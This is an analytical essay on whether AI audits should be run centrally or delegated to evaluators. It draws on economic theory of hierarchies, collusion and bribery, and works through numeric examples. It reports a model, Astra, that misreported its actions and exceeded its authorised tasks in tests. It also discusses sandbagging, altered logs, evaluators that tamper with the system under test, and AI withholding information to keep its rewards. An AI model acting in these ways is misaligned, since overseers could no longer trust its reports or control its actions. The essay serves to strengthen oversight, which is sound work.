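# Central or Delegated Auditing of AI Systems When Evaluators Know More Than the Principal

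## The choice between one central team and many evaluators

In an AI audit, evaluators examine an AI system, or the company that builds it, and report how much risk the system carries to a principal, such as a board of directors, a regulator or the public. The principal usually cannot run the tests itself, so it depends on people, and increasingly on other AI models, that know more than it does. It can ask these evaluators for reports and keep the decision, or it can hand over the decision as well, to one evaluator or to several. Economists have long studied the same choice in firms, procurement and regulation, and a smaller literature adapts their results to AI. No single study seems to have compared all the arrangements for AI, so much of the comparison rests on theorems about companies and on evidence from other kinds of inspection.

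OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in September 2026 over GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. In some tests Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. OpenAI shelved the release. A company in this position can also choose something between release and shelving, such as holding the model back for a month or releasing it without access to email and payments. Outsiders could not judge which option the results justified. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, OpenAI's head of safety systems said that Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the public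 never learned which two.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, and it can demand safeguards, including a halt to a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, cites testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. The group adds that the committee consists of part-time board members and that there is no public evidence of dedicated staff to help them with oversight. Rai does not say whether the committee took part in the Astra decision. If it did, and a member received a summary with a lower score for staying within scope, the member would have to ask the people who ran the test whether the drop was large enough to matter and whether they had tried ten scenarios or ten thousand. The OpenAI Foundation has narrowed this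 gap in knowledge by appointing Paul Christiano, who worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government, to the committee, but even an expert member sees only what reaches the committee.

The *principal* is the party the audit is done for, and the one who bears the harm if it fails. In this example, the principal is the committee, which stands in for the public, who bear most of the harm. The *developer* is the team or company whose system is being audited. An *evaluator* is a person, organisation or AI model that examines the system and learns something the principal does not know. OpenAI's safety team counts as an evaluator here, even though the developer employs it.

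### What evaluators know and the principal does not

*Private information* is what one party knows and another cannot observe directly. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who hold private information and may misreport it when that pays. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) applies this idea to AI, with the regulator as the designer of the rules and model providers as the informed parties. An audit adds a second informed party, because the developer knows things that the evaluator does not, and the evaluator knows things that the principal does not.

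Evaluators most obviously know more than the principal about test results. An evaluator who has watched a model escape its test environment can leave the finding out of the report or put it in an appendix. It is harder for the principal to check how hard the evaluator looked, because a clean report after three weeks of serious attempts reads much like one after an afternoon. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) treats this effort as a strategic choice in a game between an AI that solves tasks and an AI that audits the solutions. In this game, a heavier penalty on the solver leads the auditor to check less often.

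The evaluator also has a better idea than the principal of how far to trust the test. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes that the evidence usually comes from the system under audit, in logs, traces and self-reports that the AI agent, its provider or its host could alter. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds its theory on the resulting asymmetry, which is that a model can pass for a less capable one but not for a more capable one. If a model does something dangerous in a test, that is therefore strong evidence that it can, but if it fails to, that is weaker evidence that it can't. The evaluator may know how much weaker, and the principal probably does not.

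An evaluator may also know more than the principal about its own competence and interests. A firm that is good at network security may know little about how to test for knowledge of pathogens, and may not disclose this. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) warns that auditors inside a laboratory may go easy on colleagues because they do not want to be seen as slowing them down. Apollo sells external audits, so it had a stake in the argument, but it also conceded that external auditors have some perverse incentives.

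The right remedy depends on which of these the principal is missing. A bonus for every confirmed flaw may make an evaluator look harder, but it does nothing for one who lacks the skill, and it may make the reports worse if the test produces false alarms.

### Who looks and who decides

Arguments for more auditors often merge two questions: how many evaluators examine the system, and who decides what to do about their findings. Apollo Research's case for several independent audits concerns the first. If two audits each miss a given flaw 30 per cent of the time and their failures are unrelated, both miss it 9 per cent of the time. If they share the same blind spot, both miss it 30 per cent of the time and the second audit adds nothing. This calculation doesn't show whether auditors should have the power to stop a release. Apollo addresses that question separately, arguing that auditors' recommendations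 need regulatory authority behind them.

Taking the two questions apart gives four basic arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who looks | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central team | The principal's own staff | The principal | A board's technical staff test a model and the board rules on its release |
| Centre with many advisers | Several evaluators | The principal | Outside firms test different parts of a system and report to the board |
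| One evaluator with authority | One evaluator | That evaluator, within limits the principal sets | A regulator lets one licensed laboratory approve or block releases |
| Divided authority | Several evaluators | Each evaluator, over its own part | A security firm can withhold internet access; a biology laboratory can withhold answers about pathogens |

The first two are *centralised mechanisms*, in which evaluators report to the principal and the principal decides. The other two are *delegated mechanisms*, in which an evaluator can decide, or contract with the developer, within limits the principal sets. The outside assessors that OpenAI engaged in November 2026 come closest to the second row. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, four organisations examine different parts of OpenAI's work and will report on them. The two kinds of mechanism can also be combined.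 *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), on the use of AI by US government agencies, proposes that agencies build the capacity to evaluate their own systems while a central office reviews those with the highest impact, partly because in-house auditors may share the blind spots of the teams they review.

*Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives* (Mookherjee, 2006), a survey of the theory of firms, draws nearly the same distinctions. Its standard model has a principal, one or two suppliers who know their own costs, and a manager who produces nothing but has learned something about those costs. Under what Mookherjee calls centralisation with supervision, the principal contracts with everyone and the manager is in effect a consultant. Under delegation to a manager, the principal contracts only with the manager, who then contracts with the suppliers. The manager can know the same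 things in both cases, but only under delegation does the manager have the right to control the suppliers. If we replace the supplier with a developer and the manager with an evaluator, this is the difference between the first or second row of the table and the third. The comparison is loose, since a developer does much more than supply a good at a cost.

The fourth row has the least theory behind it. Most of the models in Mookherjee's survey are hierarchies in which each layer deals only with the next, and he left comparisons with non-hierarchical delegation to future research. Under ideal conditions, the centre can do at least as well as a delegated arrangement, because it can collect every report and copy whatever that arrangement would have done (the *revelation principle*). The case for delegation therefore depends on how real conditions fall short of that ideal.

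### Evidence, contracts and payment

Some of what an evaluator knows is *hard information*, which the evaluator can prove by showing it, such as a recorded attack that the board's own engineer can rerun. The rest is *soft information*, which the evaluator can only assert, such as an impression that the model behaved better when it suspected a test. An evaluator can still conceal hard information. Bergemann and colleagues model a capability test as a certificate that an agent can withhold but cannot forge.

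Real audits mix hard and soft information. In its 2025 review of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic, the evaluation organisation METR listed three forms of nonpublic evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. A document that predates the audit is harder evidence than an answer composed for it, though the developer wrote both. Hardness also depends on the audience. For a later report, on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received an unredacted version, so it could check passages that the public had to take on METR's word. Apollo Research's terms for working inside OpenAI, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, bar Apollo from publishing soft information it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI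 declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

A *complete contract* is an enforceable agreement that specifies what happens in every relevant case. An audit contract would be complete if it listed every possible test result and the restriction that follows from it. An *incomplete contract* leaves some cases open, so it matters who has the right to decide them. For example, an agreement to test for cyberattack skills is incomplete if it does not specify what happens when the model detects the test. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists reasons why contracts between people are routinely incomplete. The parties cannot foresee every case, and drafting and enforcement cost money. Some facts are visible to both sides but cannot be proven in court. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to fill it when they know more.

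OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, had a gap of this last kind, although it is not a contract with an evaluator. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework left the safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities to a future update, and OpenAI then placed a model in that category for cyber operations before it had written the update. Somebody had to decide what to do in the meantime, because the framework did not specify it.

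A rule is *incentive compatible* if telling the truth under it is in each party's own interest. A flat audit fee is not incentive compatible when the developer prefers clean reports and picks next year's evaluator. Letting the board pick would remove that particular reason to misreport. *Collusion* is a hidden agreement between evaluator and developer, or among evaluators, against the principal's interest. For example, a developer might promise an evaluator future work in return for a mild report.

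An *information rent* is the extra payment a party earns because it knows something others do not. A testing firm that knows a job takes two days can bid as though it took ten. *Limited liability* caps how much a party can be made to pay or lose. A firm with $5 million in assets cannot pay for $1 billion of damage after a careless audit. Mookherjee explains that a principal can sometimes recover expected rents by charging for the contract up front, but this fails when the other side cannot bear the loss, as under limited liability.

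### When the evaluator is an AI model

In place of a signed contract and a salary, an AI evaluator has the rewards that shape it in training, the permissions it has when it works, and the prospect that the principal will retrain or replace it. Bergemann and colleagues put rewards and permissions into one framework. A training reward can favour an action by a little or a lot, and a permission is the extreme case in which the action is either allowed or forbidden. Some of this control is firmer than any a principal has over a person. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) notes that a designer who does not know what an AI agent wants or can do may still be able to cut off its tools, computing resources or deployment.

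Bergemann and colleagues observe that increasing a reward of this kind in training need not cost money and has no natural limit. They use this to show that, under strong assumptions about what agents believe about one another, a designer could bring about any feasible behaviour. Information rents and limited liability, which strongly shape contracts with people, need not constrain such a designer.

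The analogy between human auditors and AI evaluators is weak on incentives, where it seems most useful. An employer can be fairly sure that a human auditor wants money. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely, but Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences it produces are opaque. On one of their readings, "preferences" is only shorthand for a model's stable pattern of choices. The threat of replacement is an even less reliable incentive. It disciplines an AI evaluator only if the prospect changes the model's behaviour, and the change may be for the worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI more advanced than those of 2018 might withhold information to preserve its rewards if it expected them to be rewritten.

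They also stress what a written reward leaves out. Suppose a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase appears in its path. If its reward doesn't mention vases, it knocks the vase over. A person working under the same contract would walk around the vase, because courts, custom and reputation supply terms that the contract omits. By the same logic, an AI evaluator rewarded for each flaw it finds might tamper with the system under test until flaws appear. Language models trained on human writing have learned far more of these unwritten terms than the robot, but Astra's habit of exceeding its authorised tasks suggests that they do not apply them reliably. An AI auditor, unlike a human one, can also run on the client's computers. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* warns that it may do so, or hold the client's credentials, even when the people in charge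 of it are independent.

### A flaw of unknown severity

A small model makes it possible to compare the arrangements numerically. A system has a flaw of severity *s*, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 (harmless) and 1 (the worst possible). Someone must choose a level of restriction *a*, where 0 means full release and 1 means no release. The principal wants the restriction to match the flaw, *a* = *s*, and its loss is (*a* − *s*)². A mismatch of 0.1 produces a loss of 0.01 and a mismatch of 0.5 produces a loss of 0.25, so large errors are penalized far more heavily than small ones. The model treats too much restriction as equally bad as too little, a doubtful simplification for flaws that could cause a catastrophe.

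The evaluator knows *s* and the principal does not. The evaluator would choose *s* + *b*, where its *bias*, *b*, is the difference between its preferred decision and the one the principal would make with the same information. An evaluator who fears blame for an accident has a positive bias. With *b* = 0.1 and a flaw of 0.6, it wants a restriction of 0.7. The lenient colleague in Apollo Research's warning has a negative bias, and with *b* = −0.1 would choose 0.5 for the same flaw. In the basic version, the principal knows *b*, the evaluator learns *s* at no cost, and the test is never wrong. These assumptions separate the effects of conflicting interests from those of effort and skill. Bergemann and colleagues use the same uniform distribution and squared losses in their model of AI oversight, where the biased parties are a strong AI that acts and a weaker AI that monitors it.

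Suppose now that the principal ignores the evaluator and picks one restriction for all cases. Its average loss is

∫₀¹ (*a* − *s*)² d*s* = (*a* − ½)² + 1/12.

Without evaluators, the principal does best by choosing *a* = ½, a middling restriction whatever the flaw, and loses 1/12, or about 0.083, on average. Any arrangement under which the principal loses more than this is worse than having no evaluators.

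## Theory with complete contracts: when central control does at least as well

If the principal hands the decision to an evaluator with bias *b*, the principal loses *b*², whatever the flaw. With a bias of 0.1, the loss is 0.01, far less than the 0.083 the principal loses without an evaluator. (The loss is slightly smaller near the top of the scale, because no restriction can exceed 1, but the difference is negligible.)

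The principal can get the same result without delegating the decision. It asks the evaluator for the severity and promises to impose a restriction 0.1 higher than the reported severity. An honest report then produces exactly the restriction the evaluator wants, so the evaluator has no reason to lie. The principal again loses 0.01.

### How the centre copies a delegated arrangement

The revelation principle extends this trick to any delegated arrangement. For example, several evaluators might bargain with a developer and with one another. Each party acts on what it knows, and their actions together determine an outcome, such as a price, a level of access or a restriction. The centre works out in advance which outcome would follow from each combination of things the parties might know. It then asks every party to report what it knows and commits to imposing the corresponding outcome.

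A party that lies to the centre gets what it would have got under delegation by acting as though it knew something else. It could have acted that way under delegation but didn't, because it would not have gained, so it doesn't gain by lying to the centre either. The centre can therefore get the same outcome as under delegation, and since it is also free to choose a different rule, it can always do at least as well.

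Mookherjee likens this to an argument from the 1930s debate about socialism, when Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner held that a planner could reproduce the incentives of a market. Friedrich Hayek objected that they had left out the cost of communicating with the planner and the planner's limited capacity to use what it heard. The revelation principle leaves these out too. Mookherjee lists what it requires:

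- Communication between the principal and the other parties costs nothing.
- The principal can process everything it hears at no cost.
- A complicated contract costs no more than a simple one.
- The other parties do not collude.
- The principal can commit to a rule in advance and will not renegotiate it later.

When all of these hold, the centre can sometimes do much better than copy delegation. Suppose two evaluators both know the severity, and each has a bias of 0.1 in either direction. The principal promises to impose the reported severity if their reports agree. If the reports differ, it will impose a restriction more than 0.2 away from both, and the scale always has room for such a restriction. An evaluator who expects the other to be honest does best by being honest too, because the truth leaves it 0.1 from its preferred restriction and a lie leaves it further away. The principal learns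 the severity and loses nothing, whereas it would lose 0.01 if it let either evaluator decide alone.

This scheme would be fragile in practice. Two evaluators who are biased in the same direction would both gain by agreeing to overstate the flaw by 0.1, which is why the list rules out collusion. If the tests are slightly noisy, honest reports will differ and trigger the penalty. When reports differ, the principal will also be tempted to choose a restriction close to the reported values instead of the absurd one it promised, and evaluators who foresee this have less reason to be honest.

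Celik, Shin and Strausz (2018), in *Aggregate Information and Organizational Structures*, study another way a principal can break its word. Two subunits of an organisation each know whether they are efficient. The principal hears from both but announces only the total, which determines the size of a project and what each subunit earns. If the principal always announces the true total, centralisation is better. But when both subunits report that they are inefficient, the contract may prescribe a project so small that the principal would gain by announcing a better total. To remove this temptation, the contract has to make less use of the reports. Alternatively, one subunit can report through the other, which passes on the total. The principal then pays more in information rents but can no longer misstate the total, and this arrangement works better when the subunits are likely to be efficient.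 The principal delegates the collection of reports but not the decision. A board that combined several evaluators' findings into a single public risk rating could face a similar temptation.

### Buying an audit through an intermediary

Delegation can be costly even if the evaluator has no view on how strict to be, because the evaluator also wants to earn money. Suppose an audit is worth 10 to the principal. The developer has to cooperate by freeing up engineers and opening its systems, which costs it something between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. Only the developer knows the amount. If the principal offers a price *p*, the developer accepts when its cost is below *p*, which has a probability of *p*/10. The principal's expected gain is

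(10 − *p*) × *p*/10,

which is largest at *p* = 5. The principal gets an audit half the time and gains 2.5 on average. Every audit would have been worth its cost, but a higher offer would also mean paying more to developers who would have accepted 5.

Suppose the principal works through an intermediary who knows no more about the developer than the principal does. The principal pays the intermediary a fee for each completed audit, and the intermediary keeps whatever it doesn't pass on to the developer. By the same calculation as before, the intermediary does best to offer the developer half of its fee. The principal's best fee is still 5, so the developer gets an offer of 2.5 and accepts a quarter of the time. The principal's gain falls to 5 × ¼ = 1.25.

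Economists call this *double marginalisation*. Two parties in a chain each lower the price they offer to keep a margin, and together they lower it too far. A second intermediary would halve the principal's gain again, to about 0.63. McAfee and McMillan (1995), in *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale*, argue that the cost of private information rises in this way with the distance between the person who has it and the person who decides, and that a firm with a long hierarchy may not survive in a competitive industry.

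The principal can avoid the second mark-up by charging the intermediary 2.5 upfront and paying it the full 10 for each audit. The intermediary now faces the principal's original problem, so it offers the developer 5, earns 2.5 on average and breaks even after the fee. The principal again earns 2.5. However, half the time the developer refuses and the intermediary loses 2.5. If limited liability protects it from such a loss, the principal can't charge the fee.

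An evaluator who knows the developer's cost could be worth much more. If it reports honestly, the principal offers each developer exactly its cost, every developer accepts, and the principal gains 10 − 5 = 5 on average. The evaluator has no reason to lie, because its pay does not depend on its report and the model rules out bribes. If the principal instead pays the evaluator per audit and leaves it to deal with the developer, the evaluator offers the developer only its cost and keeps the rest of the fee. The audit happens whenever the developer's cost is below the fee, so the principal is in the same position as when it faced the developer alone. It pays 5 per audit and gains 2.5 on average. The evaluator now collects the rent that the developer would have kept, and the principal gains nothing from the evaluator's knowledge.

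This can change if the evaluator signs before it learns the cost. The principal can then pay 10 per audit and charge 5 upfront. The evaluator orders every audit and breaks even on average, and the principal gains the full 5. But an evaluator that discovers a cost of 8 loses 3, so this again works only if the evaluator can bear losses.

| Arrangement | Chance of an audit | Principal's average gain |
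|---|---|---|
| Principal deals with the developer | 50% | 2.5 |
| Uninformed intermediary, paid per audit | 25% | 1.25 |
| Uninformed intermediary, upfront fee of 2.5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Informed evaluator reports honestly to the principal | 100% | 5 |
| Informed evaluator deals with the developer, paid per audit | 50% | 2.5 |
| Evaluator signs first, pays 5, then learns the cost | 100% | 5 |

### When delegation costs nothing

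Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1995), in *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts*, found that with enough monitoring and the right order of contracting, a principal can delegate without any loss. In the standard setting, a lead supplier does part of a job and buys the rest from a subcontractor. A lead evaluator that tests part of a system itself and hires another laboratory for the rest is in a similar position. If the principal does nothing about it, the lead evaluator keeps too much of the work, because its rent grows with its share. It also knows what the other laboratory charges, which the principal does not, and can add a mark-up. Mookherjee gives three conditions that together remove both problems:

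- The principal can observe either what the lead evaluator pays the subcontractor or how they divide the work.
- The lead evaluator signs with the principal before it communicates or contracts with the subcontractor (*top-down contracting*).
- The lead evaluator is risk neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average earnings, and no limited liability protects it from losses.

The first condition lets the principal correct the division of work. *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) describes a payment rule that does this. If the lead evaluator's unit cost is equally likely to take any value from zero up to some maximum, the rule pays it a fixed salary plus half of what remains of the job's value after the subcontractor's bill. The lead evaluator then bears the whole cost of its own work but only half of the subcontractor's bill, so it subcontracts more of the work. The second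 and third conditions let the principal charge in advance for the mark-up, as in the upfront-fee example. All three conditions are necessary except in unusual cases, such as a job in which each contribution is useless without a matching amount of the other. The lead evaluator then can't shift work to itself, so the principal doesn't need to observe how the two divide it.

With human evaluators, the principal can probably meet the first condition in part by demanding invoices and timesheets, though these won't show hidden favours. Top-down contracting is harder to enforce. Mookherjee doubts that a principal can easily stop the two suppliers from talking before the lead supplier signs, and laboratories in a small field may well know each other's prices already. He also thinks the third condition rarely fits managers, who tend to be risk averse, and better fits governments that buy from large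 corporations with deep pockets, whereas a small testing firm is more like the manager than the corporation.

AI evaluators may meet the first two conditions better. A principal can log every request an AI evaluator sends to another model and how much computing each request uses, as long as neither the evaluator nor the developer can alter the logs. The principal can also set the evaluator's instructions and rewards before giving it any access, and use a fresh copy that has never dealt with the other parties. A fresh copy helps less if the developer supplied the model. The third condition is harder to judge. Limited liability need not constrain training penalties, but the principal cannot assume that an AI evaluator will act as if it cares only about its average reward.

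A different question is whether the principal should deal with several suppliers separately or put a manager who does none of the work in charge of them. Mookherjee compares a principal who deals with two suppliers without expert help to one who delegates to a manager who knows both suppliers' costs. If the suppliers are close substitutes, like two laboratories that can run the same test, delegation hurts the principal because the manager suppresses competition between them. If the suppliers complement each other, delegation can help. A lower quote from one supplier makes the whole job more worthwhile, which benefits the other. Separate suppliers would ignore this benefit, but a single manager takes it into account. The proof of this second result relies on a restrictive assumption about how costs vary. Even when delegation helps, the principal would do better by keeping control and using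 the manager as a consultant, as long as nobody colludes.

### Delegation through menus

Thereze and Vaidya (2026), in *Delegated Contracting*, give a more general account of what a principal loses by working through an informed delegate. In their model, the principal never communicates with the party at the end of the chain and can only restrict the menus that the delegate may offer that party. The delegate learns its private information and offers one of the permitted menus, and the other party picks an item or walks away. For example, a regulator might let a licensed evaluator offer a developer a choice between a short test followed by a limited release and a long test followed by a full release.

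Their theorem identifies exactly which outcomes the principal can achieve this way. They are the outcomes that a central mechanism could achieve while meeting one requirement for each party:

- The delegate is willing to take part and to tell the truth, given what it expects on average from the other party.
- The other party is willing to take part and to tell the truth even after learning what the delegate knows.

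In an ordinary central mechanism, both parties need only meet the first standard. The second is stricter because the developer sees the menu before choosing from it, and the evaluator's choice of menu can reveal what the evaluator knows.

Suppose it costs a developer 4 to cooperate with an audit. A centre could offer to pay 8 if the evaluator has a poor opinion of the system and 2 if it has a good one, and ask the developer to agree before learning which opinion the evaluator holds. If the two opinions are equally likely, the average payment is 5 and a risk-neutral developer agrees. An evaluator with a good opinion who made the offer itself would have to show the developer a menu that pays 2, and the developer would refuse. Conversely, if a rule meets both requirements, the principal can permit one menu for each thing the delegate might know, listing every outcome that the rule prescribes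 in that case.

The loss from delegation is therefore the gap between the two standards, which is sometimes zero. Thereze and Vaidya show that a manufacturer selling through a reseller can earn as much as in the best auction between the reseller and the final customer. It does so by setting the resale price in its contract with the reseller and promising to buy back unsold goods. The manufacturer loses nothing because the best auction can be designed to meet the stricter standard.

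They also apply the theorem to an organisation that buys through one of its own divisions. The division knows how useful the purchase is but is too willing to spend the organisation's money. Under a standard assumption about how the division's information varies, the organisation should let it offer suppliers any menu that keeps expected spending within a cap. The organisation gains nothing by interfering with menus within the cap, because both sides want to obtain any given quantity as cheaply as possible. If high-cost suppliers are also more common than low-cost ones, the organisation can publish a maximum price for each quantity and leave the rest to the division, without inspecting the menus. By analogy, a board whose safety team wants more testing than the board would pay for should limit the team's budget and let the team choose the tests.

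A cap also helps in the severity example. When the evaluator has a bias of 0.1 and can choose any restriction, the principal's average loss is about 0.01. If the principal forbids restrictions above 0.9, the evaluator chooses 0.9 whenever the severity is above 0.8. That is closer to what the principal wants in most of those cases, so the average loss falls to about 0.0087.

Delegation does much worse when two partners want to dissolve a partnership. Each owns a share of an asset and privately knows what the whole asset is worth to them. The principal wants the asset to go to whoever values it more, without putting in any money. When both partners' values follow the same distribution, a central mediator can achieve this as long as neither partner owns more than three-quarters. Thereze and Vaidya prove that a principal who has to work through one of the partners cannot achieve it, whatever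 the shares.

To see why, suppose that both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and that each partner owns half. The only scheme that gives the asset to the partner who values it more has the delegate name two prices, one at which the other partner can sell and one at which the other can buy. A delegate who values the asset at 0.4 ends up with 0.08 under this scheme, less than the 0.2 its half share is worth to it, so it refuses to take part. A mediator can avoid this by running the bidding itself and keeping each partner uncertain about the other's value. The result is about ownership and does not carry over directly to audits, but it shows that a centre can help by keeping information secret as well as by gathering it.

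Some of the theorem's assumptions fit audits badly. The basic version assumes *private values*, meaning that the delegate's information doesn't affect how much the other party likes each item on the menu. An evaluator who has found a flaw that the developer missed breaks this assumption, because the flaw changes what a release is worth to the developer. Thereze and Vaidya extend the theorem to some cases in which the other party's payoff depends on more than its own preferences, but the extension requires the delegate to know less than the other party about whatever affects that payoff. This requirement fits audits in which the developer understands its own system better than the evaluator does, but many audits exist because the developer may not.

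The restriction to menus also matters. If the delegate could run any mechanism, including one that takes private reports from both sides, the principal could have it run a single central mechanism and lose nothing. Thereze and Vaidya defend the restriction partly by arguing that a party choosing from a menu can check the delegate's conduct for itself. They also assume that the principal can observe and enforce the menus, and they leave collusion for future work.

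### When the evaluator cannot report everything

In most of these comparisons, the evaluator can tell the principal everything it knows. Suppose instead that the evaluator in the severity example can send only one bit, and honestly reports "low" for flaws below ½ and "high" for the rest. The principal's best response is to set a restriction of ¼ after "low" and ¾ after "high", which gives an average loss of 1/48, or about 0.021. Delegating the decision gives a loss of *b*², where *b* is the evaluator's bias, and this is smaller whenever *b* is below about 0.14. The principal should therefore delegate to an evaluator with a bias of 0.1, but keep the decision and rely on the report if the bias is 0.2. If the evaluator's bias also distorted its report, the principal would do even worse by keeping the decision.

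Finer reports quickly reduce the advantage of delegation. If the evaluator can distinguish *n* equal grades of severity, an honest report leaves the principal with a loss of 1/(12*n*²). Delegation stops being worthwhile when the evaluator's bias reaches about 0.29/*n*, which is 0.07 for four grades and 0.03 for ten. With unlimited communication and an honest evaluator, the principal should never delegate, however small the bias.

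*A theory of responsibility centers* (Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein, 1992) studies the same trade-off in a firm with two suppliers. Each supplier's cost can take any value in a range, but each supplier can send only a limited number of messages. The principal either collects the messages and assigns the work itself, or puts one supplier in charge of the other. Mookherjee reports that delegation is strictly better whatever the limit on messages, provided the limit is the same for both arrangements. The supplier in charge can act on its exact cost, which it could not fully convey to the principal.

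The result requires all three no-loss conditions, and each supplier's cost must be the product of two factors, one that depends on its private information and one that depends on how much it produces. If any of the no-loss conditions fails, the principal may lose more from the supplier in charge abusing its freedom than it gains from that supplier's knowledge. A later paper by the same authors describes the 1992 result more cautiously, as showing only that delegation is at least as good.

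That later paper, *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation* (Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein, 1997), assumes that a contract can cover only a limited number of cases, because lawyers have to write each one and courts have to understand it. Delegation again does at least as well as centralisation, and the paper gives conditions under which it does strictly better. One example has two competing suppliers, which could be two laboratories able to run the same audit, and the principal wants the cheaper one to do the work.

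Suppose each laboratory's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If both could report their exact costs, the principal would pay 0.667 on average. If each can only report "low" or "high", the principal does best to offer the job to the second laboratory at 0.25 when the first reports a low cost and at 0.75 when it reports a high one. The first laboratory does the job if the second declines, and the principal pays 0.688 on average.

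Under delegation, the first laboratory still reports "low" or "high" to the principal, but then makes the offer to the second laboratory itself. It knows its own cost exactly, so it can tailor the offer to that cost. The principal taxes any work the first laboratory keeps, to stop it from keeping too much. The average cost falls to 0.672, which recovers three-quarters of what the principal had lost through crude reports. But the principal can charge the tax only if it can see which laboratory did the work. If it can't, the first laboratory offers the second too little, the average cost rises to 0.75, and the principal would do better to decide for itself.

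Melumad and colleagues point out that when there is only one informed party, delegation helps if the limit is on messages, because the informed party can choose from the full range of actions. Delegation makes no difference if the limit is on the number of cases in the contract, because the contract can then list only a few permitted actions. An evaluator that chooses between two levels of release has no more room to use its knowledge than one that reports a single bit. To benefit from delegating to an evaluator, a company therefore has to permit intermediate restrictions.

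The early results also left open whether a centre that could go back and forth with its suppliers would do as well as delegation, because they considered only simple patterns of reporting. Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2014), in *Mechanism Design with Communication Constraints*, allowed any number of rounds of communication and found that centralising production decisions is still strictly worse than giving them to the agents. Bouvard, Jullien and Martimort (2025), in *Economics of Procurement and Organizational Design*, describe the best arrangements as ones in which the agents share information with each other gradually over several rounds, instead of sending it all through the principal. In an audit, a security firm and a biology laboratory would compare findings directly and act on them, each within its own area.

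These models take the limit on communication as given. Mookherjee suggests that it could come from a lack of shared vocabulary between experts and the principal, or from how much the principal can absorb before it has to decide. Both seem plausible for a part-time board with a release date approaching. An AI evaluator can answer as many questions as the board has time to ask, so the board's own time and understanding limit communication. The board could use other AI models to read the evidence and question the evaluator. This would let it act on finer distinctions and make central control more attractive, but those models would also have information the board lacks, and the board would have to decide how far to trust their summaries.

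## Theory with side deals between evaluators and developers

In most of the models so far, the principal could consult a well-informed evaluator without paying it to be honest, because nobody offered the evaluator a bribe. But a developer that stands to lose a profitable release has a reason to offer one. If bribes are possible, the principal has to outbid the developer, and consulting an evaluator loses some of its advantage over delegating to one.

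### What it costs to keep an evaluator honest

Jean Tirole published the first model of bribes in a three-level hierarchy in 1986. It has a principal, a productive agent and a supervisor, who sometimes obtains proof of something the agent wants to hide. The supervisor can suppress the proof but cannot forge it. In an audit, the supervisor is the evaluator and the agent is the developer, who can pay the evaluator to leave a flaw it has found out of the report.

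Suppose concealment is worth *V* to the developer, which is therefore the most it would pay. The evaluator may not get the full benefit of that money. Cash is easy to trace, so the developer might offer consulting work instead, and the evaluator would have to do some of the work and risk exposure. If the evaluator benefits from only a share *k* of what the developer spends, the best possible bribe is worth *kV* to it. An evaluator who cares only about money reports the flaw if the reward for doing so, *R*, is at least as large:

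*R* ≥ *kV*.

For example, if concealment is worth 100 to the developer and half of any bribe is lost on the way to the evaluator, the principal has to offer a reward of 50. If nine-tenths is lost, a reward of 10 is enough. (The numbers here and below are illustrative.) Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, found that the choice between two mandates for a regulator depended on such losses and on how well outside watchdogs did their job. A rule that bars evaluators from working for the developer for some years after an audit should therefore reduce the reward needed to keep them honest, even if the developer can find a way around the rule at some cost.

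When the evaluator receives the full value of any bribe the developer pays, the reward for reporting a flaw has to match what concealment is worth to the developer. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, call this a bounty-hunter scheme and point out that it leaves the principal no better off. In their model, the principal gains from a report exactly what the developer loses, and the whole amount goes to the evaluator. An AI audit can be different, because a flaw may do far more harm to the public than its concealment is worth to the developer. If the harm is 1,000 and concealment is worth 100, a reward of 100 is well worth paying. But if the reward exceeds 100, the developer and the evaluator can profit by planting a flaw, reporting it and sharing the reward.

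The scheme also depends on hard information. If an evaluator could collect 50 just by claiming to have found a flaw, it would have a reason to invent flaws, or to threaten the developer with an invented one. Kofman and Lawarree rule this out by assuming that an evaluator can't falsify evidence without the developer's help. They add that economists did not seem to have studied this kind of framing, in which an evaluator fabricates evidence against a developer.

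Heavier penalties for developers have a drawback too, because they raise the reward an evaluator must be offered to report flaws. If a regulator adds a fine of 100 for any flaw that an evaluator reports, concealment is now worth 200 to the developer, and the evaluator's reward has to rise from 50 to 100. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) concludes that the principal should not aim for maximum deterrence, even if punishments have no upper limit and auditing costs nothing. It also finds that auditors are useful only if the manager they audit has a lot to lose, so very low penalties do not work either.

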